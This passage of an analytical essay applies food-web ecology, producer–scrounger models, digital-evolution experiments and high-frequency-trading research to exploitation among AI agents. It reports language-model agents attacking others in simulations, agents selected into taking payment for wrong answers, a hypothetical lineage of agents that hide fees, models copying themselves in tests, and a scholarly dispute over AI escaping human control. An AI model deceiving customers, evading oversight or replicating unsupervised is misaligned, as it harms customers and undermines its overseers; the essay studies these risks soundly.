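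A more promising explanation is that predators skip levels. *A mechanistic theory for aquatic food chain length* gives a central role to omnivory, which means feeding at more than one level. In that theory, a top predator that starts eating further down shortens the chain, however much energy is available. An exploiter that can defraud customers directly has little reason to live off other exploiters. Chains should therefore be longest where customers are well protected or hard to reach and the exploiters are careless. The theft from JaredFromSubway fits this fairly well, since the bot reacted automatically to whatever looked like a profitable trade.

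### Food webs that assemble themselves

Ecologists can also test the energy limit by simulating the growth of a food web. *Food Web Structure and the Evolution of Ecological Communities*, by Quince, Higgs and McKane, describes one such model, called Webworld. Each species has 10 features out of a possible 500, and these features determine how well it can eat each of the other species. Food enters from outside at a constant rate, and predators convert 10% of what they eat into new predators. From time to time, the program copies a random species with one feature changed, then runs the population equations until the populations settle. Any species with a population below 1 goes extinct.

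Quince and colleagues ran the model 80 times, introducing 100,000 new species in each run. The webs had about 59 species on average, and their highest level was always 3 or 4, with a mean of 3.85. The study counts levels by the shortest route to the outside food, not by a weighted average. Only one or two species lived at level 4, and their populations were tiny because barely enough food reached them. For these settings, the formula for chain length gives an upper limit of about six levels, but it treats each level as a single consumer, whereas in Webworld dozens of competing species share the food.

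The webs never settled. About 9% of new species survived, and extinctions roughly balanced these additions. When a new species survived, its parent died out 39% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an average species, because parent and offspring ate almost the same food. The new species' prey were also more likely than average to go extinct, and its predators less likely. New species were most likely to survive if their parent was at level 3 (11%) and least likely if it was at level 1 (2%), where all species competed for one resource. By analogy, a slightly modified agent mainly threatens the agent it was copied from.

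We cannot conclude from Webworld that chains in an agent economy would be short, because its 10% efficiency is an assumption borrowed from nature. Rikvold (2009), in *Degree Correlations in a Dynamically Generated Model Food Web*, ran a different self-assembling model for nearly 17 million generations with conversion efficiency set to 100%. The typical web still had only two levels, in the sense that every consumer ate at least one producer. Many also ate other consumers, so the weighted formula for trophic levels would place some of them above 2. Perfect efficiency was not enough to produce a tall web when consumers could eat producers directly.

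In both models, the only interaction is one species eating another. They leave out trade, mutualism and owners who can refill an agent's wallet, so they offer some evidence about the form exploitation might take but not about how common it would be.

### Producers and scroungers

The biologists Chris Barnard and Richard Sibly modelled scrounging in 1981 with house sparrows in mind, and Vickery and colleagues published the version below in 1991.

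A group has G members. A fraction p of them are producers, who search for food, and the rest are scroungers, who watch the producers. Each find contains F items. The finder eats a of them before anyone else arrives, and then shares the remaining F − a equally with all (1 − p)G scroungers. If every producer makes one find, the payoffs are:

Producer: a + (F − a) / [1 + (1 − p)G]

Scrounger: pG(F − a) / [1 + (1 − p)G]

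A scrounger gets no head start, but it takes a share of all pG finds. If scroungers are rare they do better than producers, and if they are common they do worse, so members switch until the payoffs are equal. Setting them equal and multiplying through by the denominator gives a(1 − p)G + F = pG(F − a), which simplifies to

p* = a/F + 1/G

The ratio a/F is the finder's share. With a finder's share of 30% and 100 agents, p* is 0.30 + 0.01, so 31 agents produce and 69 scrounge. Suppose each find is worth $100. The finder takes $30 and splits the remaining $70 equally with the 69 scroungers. Each gets $1, so the finder earns $31. A scrounger gets $1 from each of the 31 finds, which also comes to $31. If all 100 agents had produced, each would have earned $100, so scrounging reduces the group's earnings by 69%.

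*Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others' efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard‐Dionne, 2020) drops the assumption that scroungers can attend every find. If k finds are available at once and each scrounger can join only one, the equilibrium proportion of producers becomes a/F + k/G, so more simultaneous finds mean more producers. (The abstract states the opposite, but the paper's equation and simulations both show this increase.) For example, if the finder's share is 30% and a fifth of the producers have a fresh find at any moment, 37.5% of the group are producers at equilibrium. *Information use and resource competition* found the same tendency in a model of animals that use one another's information, where scrounging became less common as food became easier to find if no animal could keep a find to itself.

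In an agent economy, the finder's share is the part of a discovery's value that the finder can collect before copiers arrive. If a weather forecast is worthless by evening, its finder may collect most of its value before anyone can resell it, while copiers have plenty of time to resell a dataset that stays useful for years. If faster copying cuts the finder's share from 30% to 5%, the number of producers among 100 agents falls from 31 to 6, and each agent's income falls from $31 to $6. In a very large group, the 1/G term (where G is the group size) is close to zero, so the finder's share alone determines the fraction of agents that do original work.

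Producing usually also costs more than copying. If each find costs the producer an extra x, the same algebra gives

p* = (a − x)/(F − x) + 1/G

If finds are worth $100, the head start is worth $30 and the extra cost is $20, only 13.5% of agents produce. When the extra cost equals the head start, the formula gives just one producer in the whole group.

Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, so copiers may serve buyers whom the finder would never have reached, in which case the finder loses less than the model implies. Copying a trading strategy does more harm than the model implies, because crowding shrinks the total profit. The model also assumes that scroungers notice every find and that producers can't hide, charge for access or sue. It can show how far scrounging would go without those defences, but not how well they work.

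### Simulations with artificial agents

The agents in these models do not decide for themselves what to do. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to model agents that do, and is now mainly of historical interest. Its predators learned by trial and error to hunt in groups on a large grid, and starved if they caught nothing. In the experiment on population size, which began with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey, the two populations rose and fell much as the Lotka–Volterra equations predict. The fitted values imply that the predator population would neither grow nor shrink with about 1,640 prey. When the researchers switched learning off and let prey breed faster than in training, the predators died out. The study could not show whether learning agents become predators, because the researchers assigned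 the roles of predator and prey in advance.

More recent simulations use language models, which can choose between honest work and attack. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Adding one sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero.

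Those percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, and all eight models are now old. The instructions also told every agent that it could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, so the test shows that some models will attack when told they can, but not that they would think of it themselves. It also doesn't show that predation can support a population, because the world had no food and a successful attacker gained at most 20 more steps of life. In a larger test with food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked, but Masumori and Ikegami reported how often agents attacked, not how much of their energy came from attacking, which is the measurement needed to establish a trophic level.

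*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2025) reports a more cooperative result. Its agents lived as prehistoric hunter-gatherers who could rob, fight, share food and hunt together. Each had a moral type, from purely selfish to caring about everyone, and passed it on to its children. In 20 runs under four sets of conditions, selfish agents did badly and tended to eliminate one another, while agents that helped everyone, or helped those who would help them back, survived most reliably. Hunting large animals worked best in teams, which favoured cooperators from the start. The instructions fixed each agent's type, with no mutation. The runs therefore show how selfish agents fare in a mixed group, but not whether a selfish mutant could invade a community of cooperators that had stopped watching for one.

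In other simulations, agents compete without being able to take anything from one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models decide repeatedly whether to use a resource with limited capacity. Populations with varied models and learning overloaded the resource more often than simple ones when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but did better when there was more room. With room for only one, the most successful type of agent won 84% of its rounds while the system was overloaded 92% of the time. The overload came from crowding rather than exploitation, so some agents can prosper in a failing system without preying on others.

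Regmi (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated Nepali town, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Across 91 runs, money gradually stopped moving. When Regmi gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of it long afterwards, and they spent only 3% to 4% of any extra money. If 3% to 4% were the transfer efficiency, the formula would allow two or three levels in the $1,000,000 market above. Hoarding leaves little income for a parasite that takes a cut of each payment, but it gives a thief large idle balances to steal. The result may reflect the language models more than agent economies in general, since replacing the model changed every outcome that Regmi measured.

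*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which agents could go bankrupt. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different instructions, earned 100 units per round for answering an arithmetic question. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that ignored mistakes but charged one unit per token (a small piece of text) written, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average response length fell from 309 tokens to 160.

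The agents in the second market were paid for answers that were mostly wrong, which resembles parasitism on a customer who never checks. They could not exploit one another because they never traded or communicated. The average agent still failed the invasion condition at the end, spending 160 units per round to earn 100. The population survived because every replacement started with 1,000 units, the equivalent of a refill from a principal.

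## Replication and selection among software agents

Exploitation can arise through selection among copied variants or through design. In the simulated market that did not account for mistakes, wrong answers spread through selection because profitable agents were copied, even though no one had asked for wrong answers. In the case of design, a principal builds an exploiter because it makes money, as the operator of JaredFromSubway presumably did.

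The two routes call for different remedies. Catching the people who design exploiters should reduce the number of exploiters that come from design, but selection can produce exploiters even in a market where every owner is honest. The routes also overlap, because an owner who starts a hundred variants of an agent and keeps the five that earn most has set up the selection process without designing the strategies that succeed in it.

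### What selection requires

Selection requires copying (replication) and differences among the copies (variation). The copies must also resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population (inheritance), and their differences must affect how many further copies they leave (differing success).

Suppose an inherited trick lets an agent leave 1 + s copies for every copy that an ordinary agent leaves, and a fraction u of those copies lose the trick. While the trick is rare, it spreads only if

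(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

A trait that lets agents make 10% more copies of themselves per generation than other agents do will spread if fewer than about 9% of copies lose it. If no copies lose it, it grows from 1% of agents to half of them in 48 generations, which is about seven weeks for agents that copy themselves daily.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists where these ingredients might occur in an agent and the software around it. The table shows these candidates alongside cases where the ingredient is missing.

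| Condition | What could supply it | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | An operator or an agent starts a new instance | The copy sits on a disk and never runs |
| Variation | Rewritten prompts, fine-tuning, merged models, new tools | All copies are identical |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, skills, adapters or code that pass to the new instance | Each instance starts from the same blank state |
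| Differing success | Profit, test scores, users' attention, avoiding shutdown | The owner funds every variant equally |

Memories here are notes that an agent saves between tasks, skills are stored procedures, and adapters are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Agents that rent a model over the internet usually can't alter its weights, so they pass on traits through the text and code around the model. Text is easy to copy exactly, so an agent that discovers a trick and writes it into its memory can pass it to a copy within hours. A deer, by contrast, can learn to avoid wolves, but its offspring don't inherit that knowledge genetically.

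Agents can also take useful parts from agents they don't descend from. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. This exchange would speed up evolution, but it would also make it harder to tell what is evolving, because a skill can spread to thousands of unrelated agents without any of them reproducing.

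### Programs that evolved to exploit one another

Digital evolution dates to at least 1961, when Bell Labs created the program Darwin. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates two kinds of experiment. In evolutionary computation, a central routine scores every individual and picks the parents of the next generation. In evolutionary self-replication, individuals that meet the conditions for survival keep running, and those that last longer tend to copy themselves more often. Evolutionary self-replication is the better test of whether exploitation arises when nobody rewards it.

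In an early attempt in 1989, Steen Rasmussen, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, filled a simulated computer with self-copying programs written in the language of Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a shared memory. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the programs overwrote their neighbours whenever they tried to copy themselves, so the populations soon died out.

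The biologist Thomas Ray overcame this problem with Tierra, which he introduced in 1991 in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra's programs competed for processor time and for space in a shared memory. Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand but set no goals for its descendants, and the simulator altered their code only by flipping single bits at random.

Tierra's programs could run one another's code. Some short programs appeared that lacked copying instructions and used those of a longer neighbour. Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites. Some hosts also captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code, which let them produce two offspring at once (Ray 1996). These "hyper-parasites" could quickly eliminate the parasites. Later programs could copy themselves only in groups, by passing control from one member to the next. According to a text in the archive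 of Ars Electronica, an arts festival, cheats then inserted themselves between the members and seized control just long enough to make the group copy the cheats' code.

A chart of these programs' income would be much flatter than the four or five levels their parasitism suggests. Their income was processor time, and every program, including the parasites, received some directly from the simulator. If the simulator is the basal source, at level 1, hosts and parasites are both at level 2, because a parasite borrows code and not time. A hyper-parasite that gets half its time from a captured processor is at level 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5. The original parasites were scroungers, since running a neighbour's code doesn't use it up. Their hosts presumably lost out mainly because the parasites filled memory that the hosts' offspring needed. The hyper-parasites were exploiters in the full sense,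 because their victims could no longer use the processor time they took.

Tierra is the clearest evidence that exploitation can arise without anyone designing it, but its parasites depended on a system in which any program could run any other program's code. An agent that sells answers through a paid interface doesn't share its code, so a Tierra-style parasite would have nothing to run. Agents that publish their skills in an open library are more exposed to this kind of parasitism.

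### Hosts, parasites and shared resources

Avida, a 1993 system inspired by Tierra, gives each program private memory. Programs receive processor time in proportion to their length, plus a bonus for performing logical operations on numbers from their environment. An ancestor of 20 instructions that could only copy itself evolved into programs of several hundred instructions that performed a good fraction of the 78 rewarded operations.

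Programs in Avida have private memory, so they cannot borrow each other's code as parasites do in Tierra, and researchers who wanted parasites had to modify the system to allow them. In those experiments, the logical tasks two programs share determine how they interact. In a 2014 Avida study by Zaman and colleagues, cited in Seoane and Solé's *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019), parasites made their hosts more complex and better able to evolve further.

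Adami proposed a different experiment, on resource scarcity. Each logical operation would require one resource and convert it into another: A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Adami expected either a generalist that performed all three operations or colonies of specialists that lived on one another's products. The specialists would depend on one another without exploitation, because each would use what another had finished with. These outcomes were predictions, and Adami warned that the approach did not cover food webs or predators.

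Seoane and Solé's own model is simpler than Avida. A host tries to predict n bits of a random string, pays c for each guess and earns r for each correct one. If it gets a fraction p right, its net income is

(p − c/r)rn

A parasite plays the same game, but it predicts the host instead of the string, and its rewards come out of the host's income. Suppose a host makes 10 guesses at a cost of 0.5 each, gets 65% right and earns 1 for each correct guess. Its net income is 1.5. If a parasite makes 4 guesses about the host, gets 70% right and collects 0.5 for each correct guess, it takes 1.4 and leaves the host with 0.1.

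Hosts can defend themselves by behaving more randomly, but they then predict the string less well. When parasites took a moderate amount per correct guess, some randomness starved them and left the host better off. When they took a lot, they survived however randomly the host behaved, so the host did best by tolerating them. When Seoane and Solé let both evolve, hosts and parasites usually drove each other towards greater complexity, although in some runs the complexity of the whole ecosystem collapsed, sometimes for hundreds of generations. Even the simplest parasites could drive hosts extinct in conditions the hosts would otherwise have survived.

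A trading bot that forecasts another bot's orders is much like these parasites, and Seoane and Solé mention traders as a possible application. But their model includes parasites from the start, so it can show how parasites affect a population but not how readily they arise.

### Recent experiments with self-copying programs

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written replicator, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the experiment did not score them. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds. This happened roughly as often without random mutation, so the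 researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), has weakened that conclusion. The 2024 study could recognise replicators only once they had taken over, but *BFF* used a detector that tests individual programs. The first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs tested when programs interacted, 29 million when they were purely random, and 94,000 when they were random but had a better mix of bytes. (The paper calls this last result a 25-fold improvement over interaction, but it seems to compare the number of programs with the number of interactions; per program tested, the improvement is about 50-fold.) Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it is necessary for them to spread, because a program that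 never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

Neither study suggests that AI agents will start copying themselves by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant in which it was 25. No replicator appeared in either, even after billions of executions. An agent's code and prompts are much longer, so its first copies will come from people or from an agent that can already copy files.

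Language models change how variation arises. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to write and revise Core War programs. A Core War program wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. Programs the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents. The researchers then evolved a separate specialist against each opponent. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

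In a longer experiment, each new program had to fight the winners of earlier rounds, which produced programs that did better against a wide range of opponents. One beat 80% of the human-written programs. Programs from separate runs became more similar in behaviour while their code stayed as varied as before, which suggests that unrelated developers could end up with agents that compete similarly. But the trend was weak, and Kumar and colleagues found it only when they pooled many runs.

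The scoring rule required aggression by rewarding programs for outliving their opponents, so the aggression in this experiment is not a discovery. The result is more informative about the speed of evolution. Most random changes break a program, but a language model can propose changes with a reasonable chance of working.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection would make AI systems selfish, and the claim has been in dispute since. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. He regarded competition between AI companies as selection of this kind.

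Friederich and Boudry (2025) answered in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so as intelligent planners take charge of it. They compared AI development to domestication. Developers decide which systems to copy and can choose docile, obedient ones, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. They agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

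The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems, and cite Tierra as one example.

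Breeding AI may also be less safe than domestication suggests, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper from Szathmáry's institute. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them. Any imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper accepted that self-improving systems remained in sandboxes, that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, and that the breeder scenario was less likely to end in catastrophe.

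Boudry replied to the paper in *PNAS* in July 2026 with a shortened version of an earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The essay disputes the claim that current methods are edging towards an ecosystem. One of the paper's main examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry points out that people chose the tests that decide which agents reproduce. The paper had also argued that many users select among openly downloadable models, some of them for engagement or offensive ability. Boudry considers these users breeders too, even when their intentions are bad, and compares them to the thousands of people who bred dogs without any central plan.

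Boudry concedes it is plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose at some point, by accident or malice, and that it would probably be very hard to eradicate. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side has won permanently.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so a system that fails rarely but disastrously could pass their tests. They also invoke the precautionary principle and note that recent models have copied themselves in tests. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible.

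In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Both sides now support restrictions on replication and disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

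Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is still not blind. This is more reassuring about AI systems escaping control than about their exploiting customers. The experimenters who ran the market for unchecked answers fully controlled reproduction and still ended up with agents that took money for poor work. Boudry attributes this kind of harm to human motives such as profit, but an owner who looks only at profits may not know how an agent earns them. The argument about stakes is also weaker for such agents, because if an owner copies whichever agent earned most last month, an agent that deceives customers successfully will leave more copies, whether or not it wants anything.

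### From one copy to a population

The ecosystem scenario requires much more than an agent copying itself once. The copy needs a computer to run on, and it must copy itself again before somebody shuts it down. If each copy makes an average of R further copies, the population after g generations is Rᵍ times its original size. If R is 0.5, a population of a thousand agents shrinks to about one after ten generations.

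The cost of copying can keep R below 1 even when every agent is profitable. Suppose an agent earns $6 a day, costs $5 a day to run and needs $30 to set up a copy. If it lasts 20 days, it saves $20, which pays for only two-thirds of a copy. It would have to earn $6.50 a day to replace itself. A principal can make up the difference, as principals do for nearly all agents except a few that try to cover their own costs. The principal then decides which lineages continue, so the selection is a form of breeding.

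A capable replicator can also die out by chance. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working replicator among their random programs, replicators took over in only 22% of short runs. A partner program can overwrite a lone replicator before the replicator has made a second copy.

Growth alone isn't selection either. A million identical agents would have no differences for selection to act on. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) notes that computer viruses and worms copy themselves but cannot evolve. Even replicators that do vary may fail to evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) searched 3 billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of these could evolve, but some never did.

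Boudry argues that settling the dispute would take evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that deception is heritable and helps them reproduce. To check this, researchers would need to know which agents descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and adapters.

If the records showed that agents which hide fees leave an average of 1.3 copies each, while otherwise similar agents leave 1.0, researchers could move the fee-hiding instruction from one lineage to another to see whether the advantage moves with it. If it did, they would next need to check who chose and paid for the copies. An advantage that exists only where owners choose the copies is a product of breeding, even if the owners never knew about the fees. An advantage that persists where agents pay for their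 own copies and nobody approves them would be strong evidence for the ecosystem scenario. Neither side presented such a comparison in the July exchange. If copying stays cheap for years and the most numerous variants are still the ones that owners chose, Boudry's view will look much stronger.

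## Predatory trading by fast algorithms

There are almost no records of which agents were copied from which, but exchanges have logged automated traders' orders for years, often to the microsecond. Most of these programs are simpler than AI agents and follow fixed rules for a narrow job. They still compete for money with little human direction, and their owners build them for profit, so they are a good place to look for exploitation that comes from design.

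### How a market maker earns and loses money

Most modern exchanges match trades through an order book, which lists the prices of current offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid–ask spread. A market maker keeps offers to buy and to sell in the book at the same time. If it buys a share from one customer for $99.99 and sells it to another for $100.01, it earns the two-cent spread, and neither customer has to wait for the other to arrive.

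A market maker risks losing money to customers who know more than it does. Economists call this adverse selection, because the people most eager to trade at a given price tend to be those who know the price is wrong. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a classic model of it in 1985, and a simplified version shows who bears the losses.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. Of every 100 traders, 20 already know which. They buy if the answer is $101 and sell if it is $99. The other 80 buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash or have savings to invest. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart, but each order is a clue. If the share is worth $101, 60 of the 100 traders buy (all 20 informed ones and half of the rest). If it is worth $99, only 40 do. A purchase therefore means a 60% chance that the share is worth $101,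 which makes its expected value

(0.6 × $101) + (0.4 × $99) = $100.20

A market maker loses money on average if it sells for less than this or, by the same reasoning, buys for more than $99.80. If competition drives market makers to these prices, each informed trader gains 80 cents and each uninformed trader loses an average of 20 cents. The 20 informed traders together gain $16, the other 80 lose $16, and the market maker breaks even.

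In an income chart, uninformed traders are at level 1, the market maker is at level 2 and informed traders are at level 3. The market maker passes everything it earns to the informed traders, a transfer efficiency of 100%. It still survives because it sets its prices to cover whatever they take. This is an exception to the rule that heavy exploitation ruins the victim and shortens the chain. A victim that sets its own prices can pass the loss on to its customers, as long as they keep doing business with it.

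Informed traders need uninformed traders too. If a fraction k of traders are informed, the ask is $100 + k and each informed trader gains 1 − k dollars. Per 100 traders, the informed traders gain a total of 100k(1 − k) dollars, which is $16 when 20% are informed, $25 when half are, and $9 when 90% are. If everyone is informed, the market maker has to charge $101 and pay $99, and nobody can gain by trading.

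### Racing for stale quotes

The informed traders in this example at least know something that others don't. Latency arbitrage requires only speed, and it works like this:

1. A market maker offers to sell a share for $100.01 when it is worth about $100.00.
2. Public news arrives. For example, the price of stock-index futures jumps in Chicago, which makes the share worth $100.05. The offer at $100.01 is now stale.
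3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, nine other fast firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange's computer processes the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains 4 cents a share, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel.

If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker wins one race in ten and loses an average of 3.6 cents a share per race. If there is one race for every 50 ordinary trades, the market maker must earn about 0.07 cents more per share on each of those trades to break even. It does so by widening the spread, which raises trading costs for investors who had no part in the race.

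Researchers long had trouble measuring these races because standard market data record only the orders that changed the order book. The data omit the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel, so a race looks like any other trade. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this problem with a complete set of about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain the messages, which cover shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

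The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed, and at least one had to fail. The second message had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cut-off was the time the exchange took to answer the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction in the data, capped at 500 microseconds in total.

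By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance alone would produce at most about four a day. Across all the shares, the first winner beat the first loser by an average of 79 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for an average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

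Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races and sent the first losing message in 85%, so slower firms barely competed. The table divides race volume by who traded against someone else's quote ("taken") and who posted that quote ("supplied").

| Firms | Races won | Race volume taken | Race volume supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fast firms that mostly take | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two fast firms that do both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
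| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

If every pound traded in a race were equally profitable, the four takers would be the only net winners, while the two mixed firms would lose slightly and everyone else would lose much more. A firm that earns all its money by sniping market makers is at level 3, like the informed traders above. The four takers may be somewhat lower, because the slower group could include ordinary investors who post their own offers, and money taken directly from them skips the market makers' level.

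The average race was worth less than £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. There were about 71,000 races a day, worth about £132,000 in total. Aquilina and colleagues compare this to a tax of 0.53 basis points on trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors were paying an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so ending the races, for example by processing orders in frequent batches, would cut that cost by about 17%.

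This is parasitism by the definitions used here, because each victim loses a little at a time and stays in business, though the losses add up. The study estimates annual race profits at £60 million for British shares and about $5 billion for shares worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It is also much less certain than the British one, because it applies a pattern from nine weeks on one exchange to every stock market.

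### Trading against a forced seller

Traders can also exploit an investor they know has to sell, such as a hedge fund that can no longer meet its lenders' demands. Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled this in *Predatory Trading* (2005). In their model, the other traders sell too, and buy back later at a lower price. The price falls further than it otherwise would, and the distressed investor gets less for what it owns.

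Suppose a fund must sell 10,000 shares that trade at $100, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. If the fund sells alone, the price falls to $90 and the fund gets an average of $95 a share, or $950,000.

Suppose instead that a rival sells 5,000 borrowed shares first. The price drops to $95, and the rival receives $487,500. The fund's sale then takes the price from $95 to $85 and raises only $900,000. The rival buys back its 5,000 shares for $437,500, which lifts the price to $90. The rival gains $50,000 and the fund loses the same amount. The final price is the same as it was without the rival, so the rival's trading has not made it more accurate.

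Whether this counts as predation in the sense used here depends on the fund's debts. The rival took $50,000 of the $950,000 the fund would have received by selling its shares alone. That is a modest loss for a fund without debt, but if the fund had borrowed $900,000, it is everything the fund would have had left after repaying the loan.

The attack works only if the fund can't wait. If the fund keeps its shares, the rival's own purchases push the price back from $95 to $100, and the rival makes nothing. But if lenders force the fund to sell as soon as the price touches $95, the rival can start a crisis with its first sale and then profit from it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that triggering such a crisis can be profitable, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and other markets. An AI agent with a fixed instruction to sell below a certain price would have the same weakness if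 others could guess the instruction.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A rise in volume therefore made it sell faster, even if the extra volume came from other programs trading back and forth with each other.

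The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Some shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

This looks like an ideal opportunity for the strategy that Brunnermeier and Pedersen described. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every trade in these futures, with account identifiers, to check what fast traders did that day and in the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded most often and rarely held a large position for long. In the three days before the crash, they made up about 34% of trading volume.

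As a group, these accounts bought while the price was falling, which is the opposite of selling first and buying back later. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price fell significantly further. During the fall, the relation between price changes and trading changed for slower market makers but not detectably for the fast accounts.

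The fast accounts probably made the fall worse when they sold their contracts, but the data give little sign that they preyed on the large seller. This conclusion applies to the accounts as a group. Kirilenko and colleagues published no figures for individual accounts because of confidentiality, so one or two could have behaved quite differently.

The evidence of everyday sniping was better. In the three days before the crash, the fast accounts normally made 34% of the purchases that hit an existing offer at the lowest ask. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15% in the first 100 at the new price. They bought the last of the cheap contracts just before the price went up. The data did not include failed and cancelled orders, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not tell whether the fast accounts were reacting to other traders' orders or using information of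 their own.

### Payment for a service, or money taken

Defenders of fast trading say it makes trading cheaper and prices more accurate. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading clearly and measurably reduced costs. But most of the savings seem to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so they support automation much more strongly than they support the speed race.

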